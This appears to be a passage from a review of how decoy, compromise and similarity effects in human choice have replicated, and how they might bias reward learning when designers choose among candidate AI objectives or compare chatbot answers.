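| | Image | 53% | 35% |

Frederick and colleagues proposed that people can make comparisons with numbers that they cannot make with pictures. Someone who reads that one television costs $11 more than another and scores two points higher can work out the price of a point of quality, which people do not do with two photographs. However, in a follow-up, the decoy did not help the target even though picnickers in Boston had accurately estimated the chance shown on each wheel before choosing. When people rated the television images before choosing, the decoy had a small effect, raising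 the target's share from 34% to 41%.

By the team's count, the effect appeared in four of five cases where numbers alone described the options, in two of five where numbers came with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 studies where people perceived at least one attribute directly. Those 27 included attempts to repeat five published experiments that had found the effect with realistic options.

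The other paper, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014), reports a broader set of tests. Of 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 73 menus in 23 product classes, 11 succeeded reliably. That is more than the four or five expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were general. Both pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions shrank the effect. One menu, for example, offered Coca-Cola and Sprite with an unfamiliar cola as the decoy.

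### When should a decoy work?

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year. They listed five circumstances in which a decoy should have little or no influence: people already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor, people differ widely in which they prefer, they don't notice that the decoy is worse than the target, they find the decoy repellent, or they find it too attractive.

Several of the 2014 menus do look like poor tests by this standard. A mouldy orange may put people off oranges altogether. The one study in which a decoy significantly hurt the target added a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two real brands. In the hotel room choice, 13% of participants picked the decoy, so evidently not all of them saw it as inferior. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) inferred from the reply that if decoys work only on people who are close to indifferent, and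 researchers have tested only such people, then the literature provides little evidence about choices in which one option is plainly better for the chooser.

The reply does not explain the results with wheels, though. Only one of the 324 people who saw a wheel and a decoy picked the decoy, so they had noticed it was inferior. Preferences between the target and the competitor were also closer to even with wheels than with numbers, which should have made a decoy more effective.

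In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) tried to meet the conditions using films, which people know and care about. In their first experiment, participants rated 200 films from 1 to 7 and returned a few days later to choose from sets of three. Each participant had given the target and the competitor the same rating, and had rated the decoy, a film similar to the target, at least three points lower. The team identified similar films by using a computer to compare plot summaries and genres. The 101 people in the analysis chose the target 50% of the time. But participants did not see many of the decoys as similar to their targets, so the experiment may not have tested the effect.

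For the second experiment, the team had other people rate how similar the films were and kept only the most similar pairs. The 135 participants in the final analysis mostly agreed that the target and the decoy were similar, and nearly three quarters of them never picked the decoy. The target's relative share was again 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 51%, which excludes effects as large as those reported in numerical studies.

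Trendl and colleagues found no decoy effect, but this may be because their decoys were inferior in a different way from those in numerical menus. In a numerical menu, the decoy is usually worse than the target on one or both of the listed attributes and better on neither, yet it still beats the competitor on one. A film that someone rated 3 is worse overall than two films the same person rated 6, and it differs in its relation to them only by resembling the target. People can't point to an attribute on which it beats the competitor. The study therefore showed that the presence of a similar but worse option is not enough to make an option more attractive. It did not test whether the effect would appear if people could see that the target film beat the decoy attribute by attribute.

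*Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2023, offers a later explanation based on the type of attribute. It separates visual attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as a bottle's volume, from those that have no natural scale, such as its colour. People can see that one bottle is larger than another, but grape and cherry have no such order. On this view, many of the failures to find a decoy effect came from options that lacked a scale, and graphs should give results closer to those for numbers than to those for photographs. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) supports this with three online experiments on scatterplots, of which two gave good evidence of a decoy effect and one was inconclusive. This view does not easily explain the results with the wheels, because a shaded area is also a magnitude.

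### The largest test

By the early 2020s, researchers had reported that the effect appeared or disappeared depending on the form of the display, the layout of the table and the order of the options. Their studies used different tasks and mostly small samples, so it was unclear which of these influences were real. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied all three at once. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the study's design before the researchers collect any data, so they can't choose an analysis to suit the results.

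The team recruited 2,293 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the participants, 1,996 chose among three options, and the rest chose between two for comparison. Each person answered 12 questions about six products: highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars. Every product had two attributes, such as an apartment's size and location. Participants saw half the questions as tables of numbers and half as bar graphs. Some participants saw a layout meant to help them compare options one attribute at a time, and others saw one meant to make them consider each option as a whole. The target, competitor and decoy appeared in all six possible orders, which, combined with the two displays and two layouts, made 24 conditions.

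The decoy effect was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 conditions after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all conditions, the target's relative share was about 0.60, meaning that people chose it about one and a half times as often as the competitor. Without a decoy effect, the share would have been 0.5, because each of the two main options served as the target equally often. In the one condition without a significant effect, the share was still above 0.5, at 0.544.

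| Condition | All six products | Two products from an earlier study | Three new products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.586 |
| Bar graphs | 0.582 | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| Order: decoy, target, competitor | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.625 |
| Order: target, competitor, decoy | 0.561 | 0.590 | 0.538 |

Layout made no difference (0.602 and 0.603), which contradicts an earlier report that the effect disappears when the display discourages comparison on single attributes. The order of the options mattered more than anything else the team varied. The effect was weakest when the competitor was between the target and the decoy, and strongest when the decoy came first with the target next to it. Hasan and colleagues suggest that neighbouring options are easier to compare, so people notice that the target is better than the decoy, and that a decoy in first place serves as a baseline. The same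 orders had produced the strongest effects in a reanalysis of an experiment in which people judged which of several rectangles had the largest area, but two of the six orders in that experiment reversed the effect.

Numbers produced a stronger decoy effect than graphs, as Frederick and colleagues would have predicted, but graphs still produced one. In an exploratory analysis, the gap came mainly from the older products. For the apartments, laptops and cars, it was under two points.

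The comparison of old and new products is the most useful part of the study for estimating the size of the effect. Hasan and colleagues took the highlighters and paper towels, with the same attribute values, from an earlier experiment by Noguchi and Stewart, where the two products had relative shares of 0.80 and 0.82. In the new study, their combined relative share was about 0.64. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers retest items that they picked because of a strong first result. The new products were not picked this way, and their relative share was about 0.58. Results were significant in only 11 of the 24 conditions for the new products, compared with 20 for the older ones, even though the new products supplied more data.

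The effect may also have been weaker because the new products' attributes were all scored out of 10, while the older products had attributes in different units, such as kilometres of ink and a brightness score. When two attributes share a scale, people can compare an option's score on one with its score on the other, and Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that this weakens the decoy effect. Like the people who chose among those apartments, a designer who sees speed and safety scored out of 10 can compare the two scores.

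Numerical descriptions do not guarantee a decoy effect either. In an earlier experiment, two members of the same team had people choose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length. They described the tasks numerically and tried many formats, but the decoy slightly hurt the target throughout. Nobody has explained why this result differs from the registered report's. Choosing a task is arguably at least as similar to choosing an objective as choosing paper towels is.

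### Relative and absolute share

Hasan and colleagues measured the relative share, which leaves out everyone who picked the decoy. This measure therefore tests independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a context-blind learner assumes, but does not directly test regularity, which concerns the target's share of all choices. Castillo similarly argues that researchers across the literature have used one name for two effects, one that violates regularity and another that violates a more demanding condition of consistency between menus.

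About 6% of choices in the registered report went to the decoy, so a relative share of 0.60 means that the target received roughly 57% of all choices, the competitor 37% and the decoy 6%. The two main options took turns as the target, so the target's average share without a decoy would be 50%. The decoy therefore added about 7 percentage points to the target's share and took about 13 from the competitor's. Regularity fails when the relative share exceeds 0.5/0.94, or 0.53. If the decoy was about equally popular in every condition, the relative share exceeds 0.53 in all 24 conditions, and the whole confidence interval is above 0.53 in 19 of them. The other five conditions all used graphs.

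In other data the two measures disagree. Frederick and colleagues repeated their television study with 4,033 people who had to answer a question before they could read a web page, and three defensible analyses of the results give no effect, a small one and a large one. With numerical ratings, the target's share of all choices was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it, so regularity was not violated. Its relative share rose from 29% to 33%, a small decoy effect. The team then assumed that everyone who chose the decoy had answered at random, and that equal numbers had picked each of the other options at random. With those answers removed, the decoy raised the target's share from 10% to 23%. Because the decoy had attracted 16% of choices, this last analysis assumes that nearly half of the respondents were clicking at random.

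Adding up choices across menus can create another error. Suppose 80% of people prefer option A to option B and no decoy ever changes that. Nobody picks the decoy when A is the target, but 20% pick it when B is the target. Over two equal groups, the relative share calculated from the pooled choices is

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.16}{0.80 + 0.20 + 0.64 + 0.16} \approx 0.53$$

Calculating the relative share for each menu and then averaging gives the correct answer, 0.50. Katsimpokis and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should separate relative from absolute shares and estimate both more carefully. When they reanalysed published studies this way, the conclusion changed in at least a quarter of cases.

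Hasan and colleagues also pooled choices, but the error is too small to explain their result. Even if 80% of people had preferred one option and every decoy choice had fallen on one side, an average decoy share of 6% would raise the figure only from 0.50 to 0.52.

### What happens when people can change their minds

In one of the two models described in the previous section, a decoy becomes more effective the longer people think, while in the other its influence wears off. Experiments with deadlines favour the first model, because the effect grew with the time allowed when researchers gave people one, two or five seconds to choose. But people could give only one answer under each deadline, so these experiments don't show whether people revise their choices when they think longer.

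In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) recorded how participants revised their choices. Participants had to buy a fixed amount of petrol and could keep any money they did not spend. Each offer listed a quantity and a price, and the best offer was the one with the lowest price per litre, which participants had to calculate. In the first experiment, the decoy had the same quantity as the target and a higher price, so it was clearly worse than the target, but comparing the target with the competitor took arithmetic.

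Participants saw each menu for 20 seconds and could switch their choice at any time. Afterwards, a computer drew one of those seconds at random, and the participant bought the option they had selected at that moment. If they had selected nothing, the computer picked an option at random. Participants therefore had an incentive to choose something quickly and to switch as soon as they saw a better option.

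In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over the competitor rose to about 25 percentage points within seconds and fell nearly to zero by the end. A lead that size means a relative share of at least 0.62, so the early effect was as large as the one in the registered report. On more than two thirds of the menus, participants changed their first choice or clicked again. The pattern was similar whether they saw quantities as numbers or as partly filled petrol cans. In the second experiment, with 198 people, almost none of them students, the effect fell to about a third of its peak. Most of the decline came from participants revising their choices, and part came from participants who waited before choosing and were less susceptible to the effect.

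The payment rule may have exaggerated the early peak. Participants who had not yet chosen an option risked ending up with the decoy. Within a second or two, they could be sure that the target was better than the decoy, but not that the competitor was, so it made sense to choose the target first and do the arithmetic afterwards.

A more important limit is that the effect declined only when there was a right answer. Gaudeul and Crosetto varied the competitor's price per litre from 85% to 115% of the target's. When the prices differed, people moved to the cheaper option as they thought longer, and the decoy effect weakened. When the prices were equal, the effect stayed large for the full 20 seconds, since working out the prices gave people no reason to switch. So time to reconsider should help a designer who prefers one objective but has not yet worked that out. It may do little for one who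 values two objectives about equally. A mistake matters least to her, but a context-blind learner will still treat her choice as evidence that the target is better.

### Choices that cost nothing

Most participants in decoy-effect studies have not lost money by choosing badly, unlike the petrol buyers in Gaudeul and Crosetto's experiments. Hasan and colleagues paid everyone a flat 50 cents for hypothetical choices among options such as apartments and cars. People with nothing at stake may rely more on whatever comparison is easiest to make, or they may answer carelessly and make a real effect look smaller. The registered report's results cannot distinguish these possibilities, although they were much the same when the team excluded people who failed attention checks or often picked the decoy.

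*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews how realistic such experiments have been, covering 460 tests of 15 context effects published over more than 40 years in 30 leading marketing journals. Experiments have become more realistic since 2015, when other researchers issued guidelines for the field, but Lang still judges the overall level low and considers the lack of economic consequences the most critical failing. The decoy and compromise effects come out best of the 15, and researchers have shown both in several real decision environments. These demonstrations establish that a decoy can work when people have something to lose, but not how large the effect typically is under those conditions. The estimate of 0.60 comes from people who had nothing to lose.

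A decoy is most likely to help the target when people read the options as quantities, can see at a glance that the decoy is worse, and have no firm preference between the other two. In those conditions, the best single estimate is a relative share of 0.60, which adds about 7 percentage points to the target's share of all choices. For a menu not selected for its strong results, 0.58 is a better guess. The figures of 0.80 from small studies are too high to rely on. When people judge whole experiences such as films or drinks, the best estimate of the effect is zero. A designer who compares candidate objectives by their scores is therefore more likely to be swayed by a decoy than one who watches videos of the resulting behaviour. Placing the competitor between the target and the decoy would reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

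## How well have the compromise and similarity effects replicated?

The compromise and similarity effects are harder to measure than the decoy effect. Hardly anyone picks a decoy, but many people pick an extreme option or a near-copy, and the pooling error described in the previous section can be larger when the added option is popular.

### Pooled results

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. The size of the effect depended heavily on method, varying by up to three times the average. The effect tended to be weaker when people traded price against quality, when the products were not durable, and when researchers compared a two-option menu with a three-option menu instead of comparing two three-option menus. It tended to be stronger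 for practical products, for options that differed on more attributes, for attributes without numbers, and when the added option was at the high-quality end.

Robot objectives are practical, differ in many ways and usually have no price, so these findings suggest that choices between them are fairly susceptible to the compromise effect. The result for attributes without numbers is more surprising, because numbers strengthen the decoy effect. If it holds for objectives, a designer who watches videos would be less influenced by decoys but no less influenced by extreme options. But Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) report in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* that no experiment in which people judged the sizes of rectangles by eye had found a significant compromise effect.

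Some of the variation comes from the choice of measure. Researchers have used the change in an option's absolute or relative share of choices, and the proportion of people who pick the middle option. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found that these measures can lead to contradictory conclusions. In an earlier version of the analysis, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), both the absolute and the relative share of the middle option rose on average across 83 comparisons. The absolute share was more likely to rise when researchers compared two three-option menus. Regularity applies only when one menu contains every option on the other, so a rise between two such menus does not by itself violate it.

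Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, covered the decoy, compromise and similarity effects in a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. All three robustly changed relative shares, while the decoy and compromise effects changed absolute shares only weakly. A context-blind learner makes errors whenever relative shares change, even if absolute shares change little. By 2025, Cai and Pleskac had expanded the analysis to 57 papers, though they still described it as preliminary in *Mapping Context Effects Across Preference, Perception, And Belief-based Judgments*. They also found that earlier researchers had drawn their added options from a small part of the space of possible options. The averages therefore describe menus that experimenters designed to produce an effect, and may not apply to menus built for other purposes.

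The best source for comparing the three effects in the same people is *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022). It reanalyses five studies and avoids the pooling error by calculating the relative share for each menu before averaging. The table gives its 95% intervals for the relative share of the target. In the similarity column, the target is the option that the near-copy does not resemble, so a share above 0.5 indicates the usual effect in every column.

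| What people chose | Decoy | Compromise | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products (48 people) | 0.60–0.66 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.49–0.59 |
| Consumer products, repeat (134 people) | 0.58–0.64 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Apartments, one per column | 0.50–0.55 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.47–0.51 |
| The likeliest murder suspect | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.48–0.56 |
| The largest rectangle | 0.51–0.56 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.51–0.58 |

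The decoy effect appears in four of the five studies, the compromise effect in two and the similarity effect in one. A simple average of the midpoints gives relative shares of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.52 respectively. The compromise effect appears in the two consumer studies, but the second result is marginal, with an interval that starts at 0.501. When Katsimpokis and colleagues instead applied the original researchers' statistical tests to the corrected shares, the larger consumer study no longer showed the compromise effect, but the murder-suspect study did. The similarity effect in the murder-suspect study was no longer significant, as its p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.43.

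### Reversals

Spektor and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which swapping a table's rows and columns changed the direction of the effects. In one experiment, 436 undergraduates used both layouts to choose among apartments whose size and location appeared as partly filled bars. When each apartment had its own row, the bars for a single attribute lined up and were easy to compare. With this layout, the students showed decoy and compromise effects, but the similarity effect reversed, so that a near-copy helped the apartment it resembled. When each apartment had its own column, they showed a similarity effect, no decoy effect and a reversed compromise effect.

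The reversal in the second layout may be less reliable than it looks. The apartments row in the table above comes from that layout, and after the reanalysis none of the three effects was distinguishable from zero. In a registered report, Hasan and colleagues found that layout made no difference to the decoy effect, but they did not test the compromise and similarity effects. It remains unclear how much those two depend on whether a designer reads her candidates across or down.

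Liu and Trueblood also found a reversed compromise effect in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*. Theirs was the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which decoys slightly hurt the tasks they were meant to favour. Online workers chose between jobs that involved counting shapes on a screen. One menu offered four screens of 12 shapes, three screens of 16 or two screens of 24, each totalling 48 shapes. In some blocks the workers then had to do the job they had picked, with a bonus for accuracy. The reversals also appeared when Liu and Trueblood used the same numbers to describe consumer goods and gambles, so they were not specific to counting.

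Liu and Trueblood showed by simulation that a model can produce such reversals if people are sensitive enough to advantages. Simonson and Tversky explained the compromise effect by proposing that disadvantages count for more than advantages. If advantages count double instead, the ranking in the robot example reverses. With the extreme option on the menu, the careful objective scores 8 − 4 = 4 and the brisk one scores 12 − 6 = 6. The middle option loses because it has no outstanding strength. Some designers may well choose objectives this way, preferring one that is clearly good at something.

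The effects also depend on how people learn about the options. In some experiments, people learn what a gamble pays by sampling it repeatedly instead of reading a description. According to Spektor and colleagues, the compromise effect then reverses, the decoy effect weakens, disappears or reverses, and the similarity effect is unchanged. A designer who learns what each candidate objective does by watching repeated runs is in much the same position.

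The similarity effect also takes less time to appear than the compromise effect. It occurs even when people have only a quarter of a second to choose, whereas short deadlines weaken the compromise effect. When people set their own pace, their quicker choices show a similarity effect and their slower ones show its reverse. The compromise effect instead develops late in the decision.

*Seemingly More Extreme*, a set of nine experiments with 9,671 people, found that larger menus lead consumers to choose objectively more extreme options. A larger menu is more likely to contain several options near each end, so none of them stands out as extreme. Results from three-option menus may therefore not apply well to the five-option menus that Mindermann and colleagues tested.

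### Choices with something at stake

Two experiments tested the compromise effect with payments that depended on people's choices. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (Molter, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), 40 people chose among three gambles while a camera tracked their eyes, and at the end the experimenters played out one of the chosen gambles for money. The team had first adjusted the prizes until each person was roughly indifferent between the gambles. The relative share of the target, the gamble that the added option was expected to favor, was 0.56 with a decoy and 0.53 with an extreme option. The interval for the second figure, 0.49 to 0.57, includes 0.50, which would mean no effect. Participants chose the decoy 2% of the time and the extreme option 27%.

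The second, an online study that used houses, found significant decoy and compromise effects of only a few percentage points and no similarity effect. Sales records from a restaurant also show that dishes gained about 5% in market share on average when a menu change made them middle options.

The compromise effect is less clear when people predict real events. *Get'cha Head in the Game* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) found decoy and similarity effects in forecasts of basketball games, but only some evidence of a compromise effect.

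All three effects may be rare in ordinary choices. Jennifer Trueblood, Bill Holmes and William Hayes found that models trained to predict naturalistic choices did as well when they ignored the menu as when they took account of it. The economist Josh Schwartzstein (2025), in *Discussion of “Leveraging Cognitive-inspired Machine Learning to Understand Multi-attribute Preference Construction”*, suggested several possible reasons: laboratory presentations may be artificial, the stakes may be too low, or the effects may need particular combinations of options that seldom occur by accident. If the last explanation is right, randomly composed menus of objectives would seldom produce the effects, but menus that software selects to be informative still might, because the software might favour those combinations.

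The decoy effect is the best supported of the three, since the registered report and most of the reanalysed studies support it. The compromise effect has solid support in the meta-analyses, and Lang's review ranks it alongside the decoy effect for realism, but its direction depends most on the setting. The similarity effect is the least tested with real stakes. Of the paid experiments above, only the one with houses tested for it.

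### A map of all the possible third options

Most experiments test each effect with only one or two hand-picked third options. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* (Dumbalska, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead varied the third option across almost the full range of possible positions. Participants first saw photographs of 250 houses, twice each, and estimated each one's rent. The experimenters then assigned the houses new rents and asked participants to rank three at a time by value for money. Participants earned a bonus that depended on how well these rankings agreed with their own earlier estimates.

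Every menu of three houses included a cheap, low-quality house and an expensive, high-quality one, chosen to be equally good value by the participant's own estimates. The third house came from any cell of a 10-by-10 grid of quality and price. Participants ranked all three, so the team could see which of the two main houses they preferred even when the third was their favourite. The analysis covered 189 people, most of whom completed two sessions of 530 menus each.

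Decoys and extreme options shifted preferences by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The team defined the strength of an effect as the difference between menus meant to favour one house and menus meant to favour the other. If the shifts are measured this way, they correspond to a relative share of about 0.52, well below the 0.60 in the registered report. A small effect makes sense because the task had a right answer, and in the petrol experiments, decoys lost influence when people could work out the right answer.

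The grid also included third houses that were better than one of the main houses in both respects. These made the house they beat less popular relative to the other, the opposite of the decoy effect. On the map, the two effects look like parts of a continuous pattern in which the third option pushes the value of nearby options away from its own. Dumbalska and colleagues argue that the compromise and similarity effects arise where this push is uneven.

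Their model is simple. A score's worth depends on how it compares with the average on the menu:

$$u_i(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(v_i(A) - \bar{v}_i - c)/s\big)}$$

Here $v_i(A)$ is option $A$'s score on attribute $i$, and $\bar{v}_i$ is the menu's average score on that attribute. $s$ sets how gradually worth rises with the score, and $c$ shifts where it rises fastest. The person takes a weighted sum of the attributes' worths and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails because a new option changes the averages. The full model allows a different $c$ for each attribute, but a single value is enough to show how the model works.

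The table applies the formula to the robot objectives from earlier, with $s = 1$ and equal weights. Each figure is the careful objective's lead over the brisk one after the addition. The two objectives tie on the menu of two for any value of $c$.

| Added option (speed, safety) | $c = -1$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy (3, 5) | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Extreme option (2, 8) | +0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
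| Near-copy (4.1, 5.9) | +0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |

When $c$ is −1, worth rises fastest below the menu's average and levels off above it. Poor scores therefore lower an option's worth more than good scores raise it, which favours balanced options. The designer shows the decoy and compromise effects, but the near-copy helps the careful objective, so the similarity effect reverses. When $c$ is 1, outstanding scores count for more. The near-copy now hurts the careful objective, as in the usual similarity effect, but the other two effects reverse. No single column contains all three standard effects, although the full model can produce weak versions of all three with other settings.

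The model reproduced the map closely and predicted held-out choices better than three rival formulas. In the data, a single factor explained 95% of the variation, which Dumbalska and colleagues take as evidence of one underlying process. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because the analysis as they describe it did not first remove people's overall preference between the two houses. Participants preferred the expensive house about 70% of the time, and a factor that mostly reflected this preference would also explain much of the variation. The correlations between the effects are better evidence, because each effect is a difference between menus, so the overall preference largely cancels out.

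If one process does produce all three effects, correcting for them separately could go wrong, because the categories overlap. Suppose the third objective scores 3 for speed and 7 for safety. This makes the careful objective the middle option, which should help it, but the third objective is also similar to the careful one, which should hurt it. Cai and Pleskac point out that the standard definitions don't determine which effect to expect in this region. Under the formula above, the effect depends on the designer: the careful objective gains if $c$ is −1 and loses if $c$ is 1.

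### One designer is not the average

People who show a strong decoy effect tend to show a strong compromise effect and a weak or reversed similarity effect. In the house experiment, the correlation across people was 0.72 between the decoy and compromise effects, −0.59 between compromise and similarity, and −0.46 between decoy and similarity. In the five studies that Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed, the correlations ranged, in the same order, from 0.23 to 0.55, −0.12 to −0.77, and −0.26 to −0.55. These patterns held up better than the average effects did when the measure changed. Molter and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.24 between the decoy and compromise effects, which was not distinguishable from zero in their small sample.

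The similarity effect in the house experiment was close to zero on average, but its strength in each person was related to the strength of the other two effects. Near-copies probably hurt similar options for some people and helped them for others, and the two groups cancelled out. If everyone were indifferent to near-copies, that relationship would be unlikely. Only 22% of participants showed all three effects in the standard direction, and an earlier study found 23%. If the direction of each effect were an independent coin toss, the figure would be 12.5%.

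Group averages can also show an effect that no individual has. For example, people with different fixed priorities can together produce a similarity effect. Cavagnaro, Pettit and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying context effect sweet spots*, criticise the field's reliance on group averages for this kind of reason, and offer a tool for testing hypotheses about individuals on the data from the house experiment.

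A reward learner usually faces one designer, so correcting for the average effect could make its inference worse. Suppose an extreme option typically gives the target a relative share of 0.54, but this designer reacts against middle options and her figure is 0.46. A learner that corrects for the average would adjust in the wrong direction and double its error in log-odds.

Measuring the designer's own susceptibility would take a long time. On menus where she would otherwise pick the target and competitor equally often, a learner would need about 190 choices between them to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative share of 0.60 at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a share of 0.54 with the same probability would take about 1,200 choices. The learner built by Mindermann and colleagues asked 20 questions in all.

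Even a precise measurement of a designer's susceptibility to these effects might not hold from one menu to the next. The students who chose among apartments showed a different pattern of effects when the table's layout changed. Eye-tracking data that Noguchi and Stewart collected in 2014 show similar variation from one choice to the next. When people mostly compared options on a single attribute, the compromise effect was stronger and the similarity effect reversed. When they mostly looked at one option at a time, the compromise effect was weaker and the similarity effect returned to its usual direction. A designer's susceptibility may therefore depend on how she reads a particular menu, which the learner cannot tell from her pick alone.

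## Do these effects appear when people judge AI objectives and behaviour?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied the menu of reward functions, scoring rubrics or written objectives from which people chose. Clark and colleagues had users rank several robot gaits, and Yu and colleagues had a volunteer pick from six videos, but neither team checked whether removing one candidate changed how people judged the rest.

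Any answer therefore has to rest on analogy. The closest evidence comes from people who chose between robot paths or between chatbot answers. A designer would normally look at such examples of AI behaviour when judging an objective, but these people did not have to think about what the system should pursue in general.

### Robot paths

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how near-copies affect people's choice of a robot's path. Online participants saw a small grid with an obstacle in the middle and were told to choose a short route from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. A control group could go around the left side or take a mirror-image route around the right. A second group had the same two routes plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Both menus also included a route through the obstacle as an attention check. Of the 80 people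 recruited, three failed the check and were excluded, leaving 40 in the control group and 37 in the other.

In the control group, 47.5% went left, so the odds of left over right were about 0.9 to 1. If all three right-hand routes are equally good, the Boltzmann model predicts that the left route's share will fall to 0.9/(0.9 + 3), or 23%. If people treat the three as a single option, the share should stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the first prediction but not from the second.

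This is a similarity effect, because the near-copies took most of their support from the route they resembled. But the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The test treats the 23% as exact, although it is based on only 40 people's choices. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value to about 0.08. The prediction also assumes that people liked the new routes as much as the original one, but participants favoured one of the three. If the copies were less attractive than the original, the Boltzmann model would itself predict a left share above 23%.

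Different people saw the two menus, so the result could come from a mix of people who always go left and people who always go right. The routes also satisfied the instructions equally well, so participants did not have to trade one goal against another, as a designer weighing speed against safety would.

### Chatbot answers

Far more data is available on chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by the resulting scores. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million of these votes, covering 129 language models, to test whether one score per language model is enough.

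Since each visitor sees only two answers, the votes cannot show what happens when a third joins the menu. They can test a different consequence of the Luce choice rule, which is that odds multiply along a chain:

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}$$

Here $P(A \succ C)$ is the probability that A beats C. The three gambles that Rieskamp and colleagues described broke this rule, probably because two of them were easy to compare. Bakshi and colleagues expected closely related language models to break it for the same reason. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters should find it easier to agree on which is better. To measure this, the team added a multiplier to the usual formula:

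$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

The scores are $s_i$ and $s_j$, and $k_{ij}$ is fixed at 1 for unrelated models. A larger $k$ means the votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. The team sorted the pairs by how closely the models were related before looking at any votes.

| Relation between the two models | Pairs in 2023–24 votes | $k$ in 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | $k$ in 2025 votes |
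|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same company | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes that were not ties, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Related models also tied more often, in about 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated ones, but when visitors did pick a winner between related models, they agreed more than expected.

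The multipliers stayed above 1 when the team controlled for the kind of prompt and for when each model joined the site. The multiplier for versions is the least stable, and falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties. The 2025 data include far fewer votes, and each of the three multipliers for that year is uncertain, but together they differ significantly from 1.

So the Luce choice rule fails when people judge AI behaviour, in the cases where the psychology of similarity predicts it will. A reward learner that used the same $\beta$ for every pair could overestimate how much a designer prefers one of two nearly identical objectives. But differences between voters may be the cause. If some visitors like long answers and others like short ones, their tastes will divide them over two unrelated models but not over two related models that write at the same length. We cannot tell from the votes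 whether the failure comes from such differences or from a change in how each person compares similar answers.

Arena scores also average over many prompts, whereas reward learning usually concerns one behaviour in one situation. Bakshi and colleagues analysed people's choices between summaries of the same text and found a $k$ of 1.17 for two summaries by the same model. But $k$ was only 1.02 and 1.08 when they analysed the two halves of the data separately, and they consider the result inconclusive.

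They came closer to testing menus with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Each screen showed up to four answers, from a pool of 21 models. They treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice and examined how a model fared against an unrelated one when its sibling was also on the screen. Because the models on each screen were chosen at random, this is close to an experiment on menu composition.

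A similarity effect was clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. When both were on the screen, the odds of choosing an unrelated answer over one of them rose by about half, equivalent to the unrelated answer's relative share rising from 0.50 to 0.60 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.67). Combining the two pairs of versions in the data gave an equivalent share of 0.54, with an interval that included 0.50. Models that differed in size or only came from the same company showed almost no effect.

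One clear result among several comparisons is weak evidence. However, people rated each answer separately, so they may have compared the answers less than they would in a direct choice. Although the dataset is large, the analysis did not test for two of the three effects, decoy and compromise.

### Policies and job candidates

Setting an AI system's objective is more like choosing a policy or hiring someone than buying beer. The person deciding often acts for others and may have to defend the decision. They also rely on scores and descriptions, because nobody can observe the result in advance.

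Context effects also appear in choices about people and policies. Scott Highhouse reported in 1996 that adding a decoy applicant could change which of two job candidates people preferred. A year later, Kaisa Herne reported both decoy and compromise effects in choices between public policies. Both experiments used hypothetical decisions and predate the large replications, which found smaller decoy effects than the early work on consumer products. The two experiments are therefore better evidence that the effects extend beyond shopping than of how large they would be.

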